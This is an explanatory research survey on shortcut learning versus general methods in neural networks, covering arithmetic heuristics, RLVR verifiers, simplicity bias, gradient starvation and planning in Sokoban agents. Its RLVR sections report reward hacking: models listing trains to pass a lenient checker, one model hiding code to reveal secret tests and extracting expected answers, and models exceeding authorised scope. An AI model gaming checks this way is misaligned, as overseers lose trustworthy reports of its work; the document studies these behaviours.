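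Heuristics can also work across different forms of a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A common group of neurons was important in all three forms, even though differences in accuracy could suggest separate, narrow skills. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 96.9% of multiplications in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. When the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from a form the model got right into one it got wrong, they corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication.

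This suggests that the model has shared heuristics and sometimes fails to activate them properly. The evidence for that failure is weaker, because these neurons help write the answer, so copying their activity may simply have copied the correct answer too. The three models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and even Llama3-70B is well behind current models, so these studies can't establish how the strongest models now do arithmetic. A finding about one task also may not extend to other tasks in the same model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining heuristics but also plans rhymes in advance.

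An exact method may still be narrow in another way. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied automata, which are simple machines that change state in response to inputs. A parity counter, for example, has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever the input is 1. The direct method updates the state once per input, so a sequence of 100 inputs takes 100 steps. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than that, but it can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the total is even.

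The group calls any such method a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. A shortcut in this sense can be perfectly correct. They proved that for any automaton with a fixed number of states, and any input length, some transformer always gives the right state with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the length. It can combine the effects of neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 inputs. Many automata, including one that tracks movement along a line with two ends, need even fewer layers.

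Ordinary training found good approximations of these methods. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of 100 inputs. But the transformers trained on parity were less accurate when the share of 1s changed, especially when the total number of 1s was rare in training, and much less accurate on longer sequences. Counting the 1s is a correct way to find parity, but these networks had learned which totals were even only for the totals that training covered.

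Recurrent networks, which process one input at a time, generalised to longer sequences. Transformers did too after the researchers trained them to write down each intermediate state and give more weight to recent tokens. As in the orbit experiment, limiting the influence of the distant past led the network to learn a rule it could apply one step at a time. Writing down the steps then let it repeat that rule more times than it had layers. Language models that developers now train on problems with checkable answers can also write down their steps.

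## Does reinforcement learning make language models more general or teach new shortcuts?

Next-token prediction rewards a language model for matching its training text, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for getting the right answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. RLVR reinforces any output that passes the check. This seems to favour general methods, because a model can't pass just by sounding like a textbook, but it can also reinforce shortcuts, because passing the check is sometimes easier than solving the problem.

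### How RLVR works

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of RLVR and its verifiers, the programs that check a model's answers. RLVR starts with a model already trained to predict text. The model writes several responses to each problem, usually reasoning in writing before it answers, and this reasoning can amount to a search through different approaches. The verifier compares each final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful responses more likely and the others less likely.

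A widely used method called GRPO decides how strongly to adjust the model by comparing each response with the others for the same problem:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

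The formula contains only the rewards, so GRPO reinforces a wrong answer that the checker accepts as strongly as a right one.

### Listing trains instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models facts about a set of trains and asked for a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound ones. In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The shortcut is to write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". A checker that only compares predicted directions with the true ones accepts both answers, although the instructions ask for a pattern in the trains' features.

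To tell the red-car rule from the list of trains, Helff and colleagues renamed the objects and checked the same answer again. For example, train0 became t1 and its car became c1, but the car stayed red. The rule still works after this change, but the list fails because it names trains that no longer exist. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the old names and failed with the new ones. This test catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train separately in detail would pass, even though it captured nothing the trains had in common.

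Each model made one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, which were spread evenly over 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows results for the 250 tasks in the five hardest levels. A "correct rule" is one that passed after renaming.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Correct rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 44% | 24% |
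| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 74% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 chat | Presumably not | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0% |

None of the eight models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR took shortcuts at any level. Among the RLVR-trained models, GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, while GPT-5 produced four and two Olmo 3 models produced none. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, but Olmo's training is public, which allows a firmer comparison. Olmo 3.1 had the same set-up as Olmo 3 32B but more RLVR, and it took 13 shortcuts where the earlier model took none.

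Shortcuts were most common on hard tasks, with 458 of 498 in the upper ten levels by the paper's count. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Its share of correct rules also rose with effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on listing when they can't find a rule.

Some lists looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several named cars, which amounts to listing the eastbound trains. The researchers see this as a possible sign that training favours hiding the shortcut. But the instructions had asked for a rule, and that alone could explain the form of the answer.

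Helff and colleagues tested whether a flawed checker can cause the behaviour by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original checker and the other from a checker that renamed the objects first, with everything else the same. In the first run, rewards measured by both checkers rose together until about step 250, after which the original checker's reward kept rising while the other levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

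This is good evidence that the checker caused the shortcut in that model, although the experiment used one run per checker, one small model and one kind of puzzle. The evidence about the GPT-5 models is less direct because they received no reward during the test. If RLVR is responsible, they must have learned the habit on other tasks with similarly lenient checkers.

Training with the original checker is a mis-scored case. A list and a correct rule earn the same reward on any one task, but listing earns more over many tasks because a model can always copy out the trains and often fails to find the rule. A model that found the rule in 44% of tasks and answered wrongly in the rest would earn 44% of the available reward, while one that always made a list could earn all of it. The Pong agents had no such incentive to copy the opponent's paddle, since tracking the ball earned almost the same points.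 Researchers could break that tie by training against a frozen opponent. For the train puzzles, more varied trains would not help and harder puzzles would increase the advantage of listing, so the checker has to be improved.

### Which checking errors do harm?

Checkers can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Program tests are more likely to err by accepting incorrect code. An attacker program found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Some developers use a second language model as the judge, and such judges have approved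 a response consisting of a single colon.

Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. In a simple model of training, the speed of learning is proportional to

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, *J* is 0.2, so learning is slow but still goes in the right direction. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Other models tolerate less, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

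A checker's mistakes do far more damage when the model can trigger them. Egashira and colleagues gave an arithmetic checker a flaw that the word "python" triggered, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the model gained too little from it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Still, the train checker fits the pattern, because it never misjudged a direction but had one gap that a model could use on every task.

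### How broad are current models?

If RLVR taught mainly tricks of this kind, we would expect models to do poorly on long or unfamiliar problems. They have instead improved quickly. The research organisation METR measures this with a time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. In 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task doubled every four months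 in the original results, and that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. A reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated, so a run that a checker accepted doesn't automatically count as a success when time horizons are calculated.

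Models have also solved problems that had no known solution to recall. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier method of this kind was only very slightly slower, but closing the gap had been a major open problem for decades. The three researchers credit the model GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas and say their own part was to verify and simplify them. The method is general because it works for every network.

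Days earlier, Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a conjecture from 1859. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they produced 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean is very strict, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it certifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended problem.

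These achievements can't be credited to RLVR alone, because the models also had extensive pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model released before GPT-6.2 Astra, attributes that model's abilities to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. But the pattern of progress suggests that RLVR contributes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, though AI companies have also targeted these fields.

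Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. The models are more broadly competent than a Pong agent, but their competence is still uneven.

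### Reinforcement learning or imitation?

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining. They usually compare it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example solutions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) used an arithmetic card game and a street-navigation task, with rules that the researchers could change after training. According to the summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B worked well under the original rules but poorly under new ones, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new rules and new images. The model still needed some supervised fine-tuning first so that it would follow instructions and use a consistent format.

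A possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a built-in resistance to memorisation.

Later studies question whether the comparison was fair to imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the example solutions in the original experiment didn't include long written reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary imitation can generalise as well as or better than reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable.

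The amount of data also matters, because reinforcement learning produces many attempts and a small set of example answers offers much less to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the two methods equal numbers of attempts, using Qwen models. Imitation then generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and it did better when the examples also came from a careful mixture of sources. The larger sets contained more unusual solution methods, which helped on other problems. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage in the first experiment may therefore have come from the number and variety of solutions. Reinforcement learning still has a practical benefit, because the model generates this variety itself.

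### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RLVR often raised this share for small *k* but lowered it for large *k*, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) recounts.

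Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. In 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RLVR makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, the model becomes more reliable but less versatile, with pass@1 rising from 2% to 50% and pass@256 falling from about 99% to 50%.

On this "sharpening" view, RLVR can only select among answers the model already produces. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal argument that training makes no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. The Kangaroo agents that never reached a reward failed for the same reason.

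An experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe supports this view for at least one model. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the right answers, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. The model may have seen the test before, since it could complete more than half of the questions when given only the first 60% of each one. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test, and other model families gained little.

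Some evidence suggests that RLVR also teaches new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts before RLVR became solvable during training. It attributes the usual fall in pass@256 to further training on problems the model already solves. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. However, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions.

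Evidence from inside the networks is also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were hardly active early in RLVR but became important by the end. It also identified other features that training only strengthened. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the model's final choice of output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The studies examined different things, so both could be right.

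*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to connect the two sides by arguing that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, and that these combine into solutions the base model didn't produce. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

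### How a capable model can still take shortcuts

RLVR rewards each answer separately, across a very large number of tasks. Training strengthens the methods that produce good work when the checker accepts nothing else, but it can also strengthen easier methods when the checker accepts their results, so one network can learn both. On the hardest train puzzles, GPT-5 mini at high effort found a correct rule in 44% of cases and used the listing shortcut in another 24%. It had some ability to find rules, whereas the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle had largely failed to learn the more general skill.

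Taking a shortcut can require skill. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it tested with the same software set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. A weaker programmer could not have done either. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts to cheat.

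More capable models don't always take more shortcuts. GPT-5 found more correct rules than GPT-5 mini and almost never listed trains instead of stating a rule. OpenAI also tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself and it covered only one kind of misbehaviour, so it is weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra would respond to a checker that accepts lists.

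## Why does gradient descent settle on the narrow solution?

When a shortcut gets more reward than the general solution, as listing does in the train puzzles, the objective explains why training settles on it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain the cases where the two get equal reward, or where the general solution would get more but training misses it. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, where researchers can control how well each cue predicts the answer.

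### Networks learn easy cues first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce networks that compute simple functions. It often helps, because a simple rule that fits the training data is likely to work on new data too. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be. They made pictures with a handwritten digit above a vehicle, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half revealed the label. Four kinds of image network reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicles did not affect their answers, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

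In other experiments, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A simple feature separates two classes with one cut, while a complex feature arranges them in alternating bands that take several cuts to separate. Given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly, networks used only the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature from data of this kind, networks learned the complex features and again reached 100% accuracy.

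The bias persisted even when the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels. Networks still relied on it instead of the complex features, which predicted every label, and they got about 95% of new examples right. Trying many learning rates and other settings did not help. But accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. By then, using the complex features would have improved the training score very little.

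A network can also learn more about a cue than its answers show. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment and found that the trained networks did respond to the vehicles when reduced to their strongest components.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared four equally useful cues. In the training pictures of simple objects, colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so any one of them identified the category. The test pictures mixed the cues, for example by giving an object the colour of one category and the shape of another. Three types of network, each trained ten times from different starting parameters, relied far more on colour than on the other cues. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size.

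To measure the complexity of each cue, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn it with a training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 parameters were not enough for orientation. They argue that far more parameter settings compute simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. In support of this, they took networks that used shape, size or orientation, disturbed their parameters and trained them again. As the disturbance grew, these networks increasingly switched to colour, while networks that already used colour kept using it even after large disturbances.

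On this account, it may not matter which cue a network learns first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar view, based on evidence that even untrained networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions. However, the training method also has an effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes purely linear networks in which ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. Training passes through a plateau before each component, where the gradient is tiny, and the plateau lasts longer for weaker components. In the same kind of network, spectral gradient descent learns all the components at the same speed. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that proving the step-by-step pattern for the whole of training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

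Theoretical results also differ on the effect of computing each step from a small random batch of examples. In the game-theory model of Li and colleagues, such batches favour correct features, while using all the data at once favours shortcuts. But *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can also dominate with random batches.

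### Once a cue works, little error remains

A network that learns a shortcut first may not go on to learn the general rule. Gradient starvation is one proposed explanation. Gradient descent learns from errors, and a network that already predicts well from one cue makes few errors from which to learn another. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that has learned to follow the arrows already predicts the best moves, so it has no errors left from which to learn chess.

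A logistic model, which is about the simplest kind of classifier, is enough to show the effect. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The shortcut *s* equals *y* in most examples but −*y* in a share α of them. The general feature *g* always has the right sign but is ten times smaller, so *g* = 0.1*y*. The model computes a score *f* = *as* + *bg*, where *a* and *b* are weights that training adjusts. It gives the wrong label a probability of

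*q* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*yf*)),

and its error on the example is −ln(1 − *q*).

Let *q*₁ be the value of *q* for examples that agree with the shortcut and *q*₂ its value for examples that contradict it. The gradient of the average error, with its sign reversed so that it gives the direction of training, is

for *a*: (1 − α)*q*₁ − α*q*₂

for *b*: 0.1 × [(1 − α)*q*₁ + α*q*₂].

Both weights start at zero, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both ½. The gradient for the shortcut's weight is (1 − 2α)/2, which is close to 0.5 when α is small, and the gradient for the general feature's weight is 0.05. The general feature is also ten times smaller than the shortcut, so its contribution to the score initially grows about 100 times more slowly.

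If no example contradicts the shortcut, α is zero and both gradients shrink as *q*₁ falls. The gradient for *b* is always a tenth of the gradient for *a*, so *b* stays at a tenth of *a*, and the general feature contributes a hundredth as much to the score as the shortcut does. The model will get wrong any later example that contradicts the shortcut, however long training lasts.

If α is above zero, the shortcut's weight stops growing when the two terms in its gradient balance. While *b* is still small, this happens at *a* = ln((1 − α)/α), where *q*₁ = α and *q*₂ = 1 − α. The gradient for *b* is then 0.2α(1 − α). The table shows how strongly this depends on α, and its last column gives the approximate number of steps, at a step size of 1, before the model gets the contradicting examples right.

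| Examples that contradict the shortcut | Gradient for the general feature at the start | Gradient after the model has learned the shortcut | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | Falls towards 0 | Never |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.002 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.018 | 1,000 |

With 1% contradicting examples, the model is 88% confident on the agreeing ones within ten steps, but it needs thousands more to get the contradicting ones right. It would eventually do so with any share above zero, but real training stops. Developers also often use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is 0.00005 × (*a*² + *b*²), the general feature outweighs the shortcut only when α is above about 2.2%. Below that, the model never learns to get the contradicting examples right. The exact figures depend on how small the general feature is.

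LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a related result for a two-layer network on a task where the general rule is harder. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input serves as the shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and the growing shortcut then suppresses the general rule. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, the network gets almost all of them wrong, even with enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

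Their proof does not cover larger shares of contradicting examples, but in simulations with larger shares, the network eventually learned the rule and kept the shortcut in separate neurons. A simplified version of their equations has the same balance point, ln((1 − α)/α). From there, the general feature grows a little over four times as fast with 10% contradicting examples as with 1%.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by its result: one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. They prove this happens in a linear approximation of a network with two features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

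They also tested a remedy, which penalises large output scores so that the network never becomes very confident and some error always remains. In one test, the network sorted coloured digits into low and high. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures, while shape could predict at most 75%. Ordinary training reached 91.1% on the training pictures but only 23.7% on pictures where the colours were mostly reversed. With the penalty, the network got 70.0% and 68.4%. It still learned colour but used shape as well, as one would expect if overconfidence had been keeping it from learning shape. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test pictures, so the size of the improvement is less certain.

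GRPO has a similar effect built in, since it makes no adjustment once every response to a problem passes the checker.

### Half of a general method may be useless

In the logistic model, every small increase in the general feature's weight reduces the error, but many general methods don't work this way. A standard example is parity, deciding whether a sum is odd or even. A network that has correctly added four of five random numbers still has only an even chance of being right if the fifth is equally likely to be odd or even, so it gains nothing until it includes the fifth. A rule that reads a single number and is right 90% of the time improves the score immediately.

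*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) tested this with small transformers that had to give the parity of the sum of five numbers. The shortcut was to give the parity of the largest number. A run counted as successful if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 examples that contradicted the shortcut.

| Training examples that contradict the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
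|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 30% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 10% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

At 50%, the shortcut does no better than chance, so it can't explain why the two-layer network didn't learn the general rule in any run. The network's successes at 10% show that it could represent the rule, so this is good evidence that gradient descent can fail to reach an available solution that would score higher. The failure depends on how hard the task is, however. With numbers below 11 instead of below 20, the same network succeeded in all ten runs at 50%.

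The two-layer results also complicate the idea of starvation, because the networks did better when the shortcut was useful. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has learned the shortcut, the agreeing examples produce very little gradient, so the contradicting ones have more influence. In the logistic model with 10% contradicting examples, each contradicting example has nine times the influence of an agreeing one at the balance point. Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 8.8 between the gradients of the two groups in a one-layer network that stayed on the shortcut, and 16.8 in the two-layer network. They did not alter the gradients directly, so this is only a plausible explanation of why the shortcut helped.

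There is less evidence that unreachable methods matter in large models, though the arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B are consistent with the idea. A long plateau doesn't prove that a solution is unreachable, because in grokking, or delayed generalisation, test accuracy rises long after training error has levelled off.

### The network may have too little room

A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. If no setting of its parameters can carry out the general method, training could not have found it, so it is wrong to say that training missed it.

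More often, the network may have room for the general method or the shortcut, but not both. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, a one-layer network learned the parity rule in a third of runs when the shortcut was useless, so it could represent the rule. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, it never learned the rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that both rules had to compete for the same parameters, whereas a two-layer network could keep the shortcut in one layer and build the general rule in the other.

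This explanation did not hold for all the tasks. In one, the networks had to give the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the shortcut was to give the remainder of the largest number instead. A one-layer network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, and the best two-layer network in only eight. Extra layers can evidently make a rule harder to find, even if they give the network more capacity to represent it.

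### The exceptions may be too rare

The rarer the examples that contradict a shortcut, the less error remains once a network has learned it. In the logistic model, cutting these examples from 10% to 1% reduces the remaining gradient for the general feature by a factor of about nine. Pezeshki and colleagues used a photograph collection that shows a similar pattern. Networks had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Penalising large scores raised that group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

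The total amount of data matters as well as the share of exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the training labels. The description includes the rule and whatever further information is needed to correct its predictions. With *N* examples, its expected length in bits is

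length of the rule + *N* × average cost per label.

Suppose the general rule makes no mistakes but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut fails on 10% of examples, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the general rule gives the shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut fails on 1%, correcting its errors takes about 0.08 bits per label, and the general rule gives the shorter description only after about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut never fails, it always gives the shorter description.

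Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and small watermarks. They varied how complex and reliable these cues were and predicted how much data it would take for networks to switch from one to another. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always make the networks more general. In some experiments, simplicity bias first led the networks to the general solution, using the digit's shape, but with enough data they switched to watermarks, which were harder to learn but predicted the training labels better.

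### What does "simple" mean?

These studies use different measures of simplicity. Shah and colleagues count the pieces of a boundary, and Scimeca and colleagues count the parameters a network needs. Marty and colleagues define simplicity by description length but estimate it from how quickly a network learns, so their results can't show whether short rules are easy to learn. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several definitions in use are not equivalent.

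A rule can be simple because it is easy to learn, has a short description or takes little computation to run. Copying the opponent's paddle in Pong is probably simple in all three ways. Parity takes one sentence to describe, but gradient descent may fail to learn it. The arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B take a long time to describe because there are thousands of them, but the model can learn them separately and run many at once. A method that repeats one operation hundreds of times may have a very short description but take too much computation for a network with 32 layers.

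Training may not favour a general method just because it is compact. Search, for example, may be a compact way to specify good behaviour but still be hard to learn or take a lot of compute to run. However, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes research in which transformers tended to learn the shortest program that fitted the data, with length measured in a language called RASP. RASP's basic operations correspond to those of a transformer, so a short RASP program is usually easy for a transformer to run.

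### Which mechanism fits which case?

In tied cases, the network's preference for easy cues is enough to explain the result, because once it has learned the easier rule, no error remains to correct it. If this is right, removing the easy cue should lead the network to learn the harder one. This happened with the banded features and with the Pong agents that had no information about the opponent's paddle.

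When a narrow solution fails on some training cases, those cases still produce error, so something more must explain why training doesn't correct it. In the cheese mazes, the same kind of network learned the general rule when training concentrated on the levels where it was doing badly. The network therefore had enough capacity and could learn the rule, so the best explanation for the original failure is that the exceptions were rare. Rarity probably also explains how KataGo's weakness with rings arose, but not why it persisted once rings were more common in training. A general method of judging rings may be hard to reach in small steps, or the network may lack the capacity for it, but no experiment has yet separated these possibilities.

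The mechanisms lead to conflicting predictions about what happens when exceptions become common. In the logistic model, the best share of exceptions is 50%, because the shortcut is then useless and the general feature improves the score from the first step. For the two-layer networks learning parity, 50% was the worst share tested. This is probably because the logistic model can learn its general feature gradually, whereas partial progress on parity barely improves the score. Adding more exceptions should therefore work best when each small step towards the general rule improves the score.

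## Which trained networks turned out to plan ahead internally?

Some networks have learned to work out future steps before they act, even though gradient descent often finds a narrow solution. The clearest cases are a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and another that plays chess. The evidence for language models is more mixed.

A network looks ahead if it represents future steps and uses them to choose the current one. It searches if it also generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and picks the best. An inner optimizer runs this search inside the network, using its own objective, so a hand-written search like KataGo's doesn't count as one.

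### A puzzle that punishes acting without a plan

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Pushing each box towards the nearest target often fails, because one box can block another's only route. In the version researchers use, each box on a target earns 1 point and solving the level earns 10 more, so a player who places three boxes and traps the fourth gets about 3 points instead of 14. Memorising moves doesn't help on new levels, because each has a different layout.

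In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network has three layers, each with a grid of activations that matches the squares of the level. It carries these activations from one move to the next, and before each move it runs all three layers three times, with each run called a "tick".

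After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, while I2A, an agent designed to simulate future steps, solved 84%. But an ordinary convolutional network solved 92%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning. In a more informative test, the researchers made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which allowed more computation but provided no new information. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, whereas a simple set of reflexes would not obviously benefit from the extra time.

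*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit from extra time appeared early, within the first 70 million training steps. As training went on, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve more of the medium levels without a pause.

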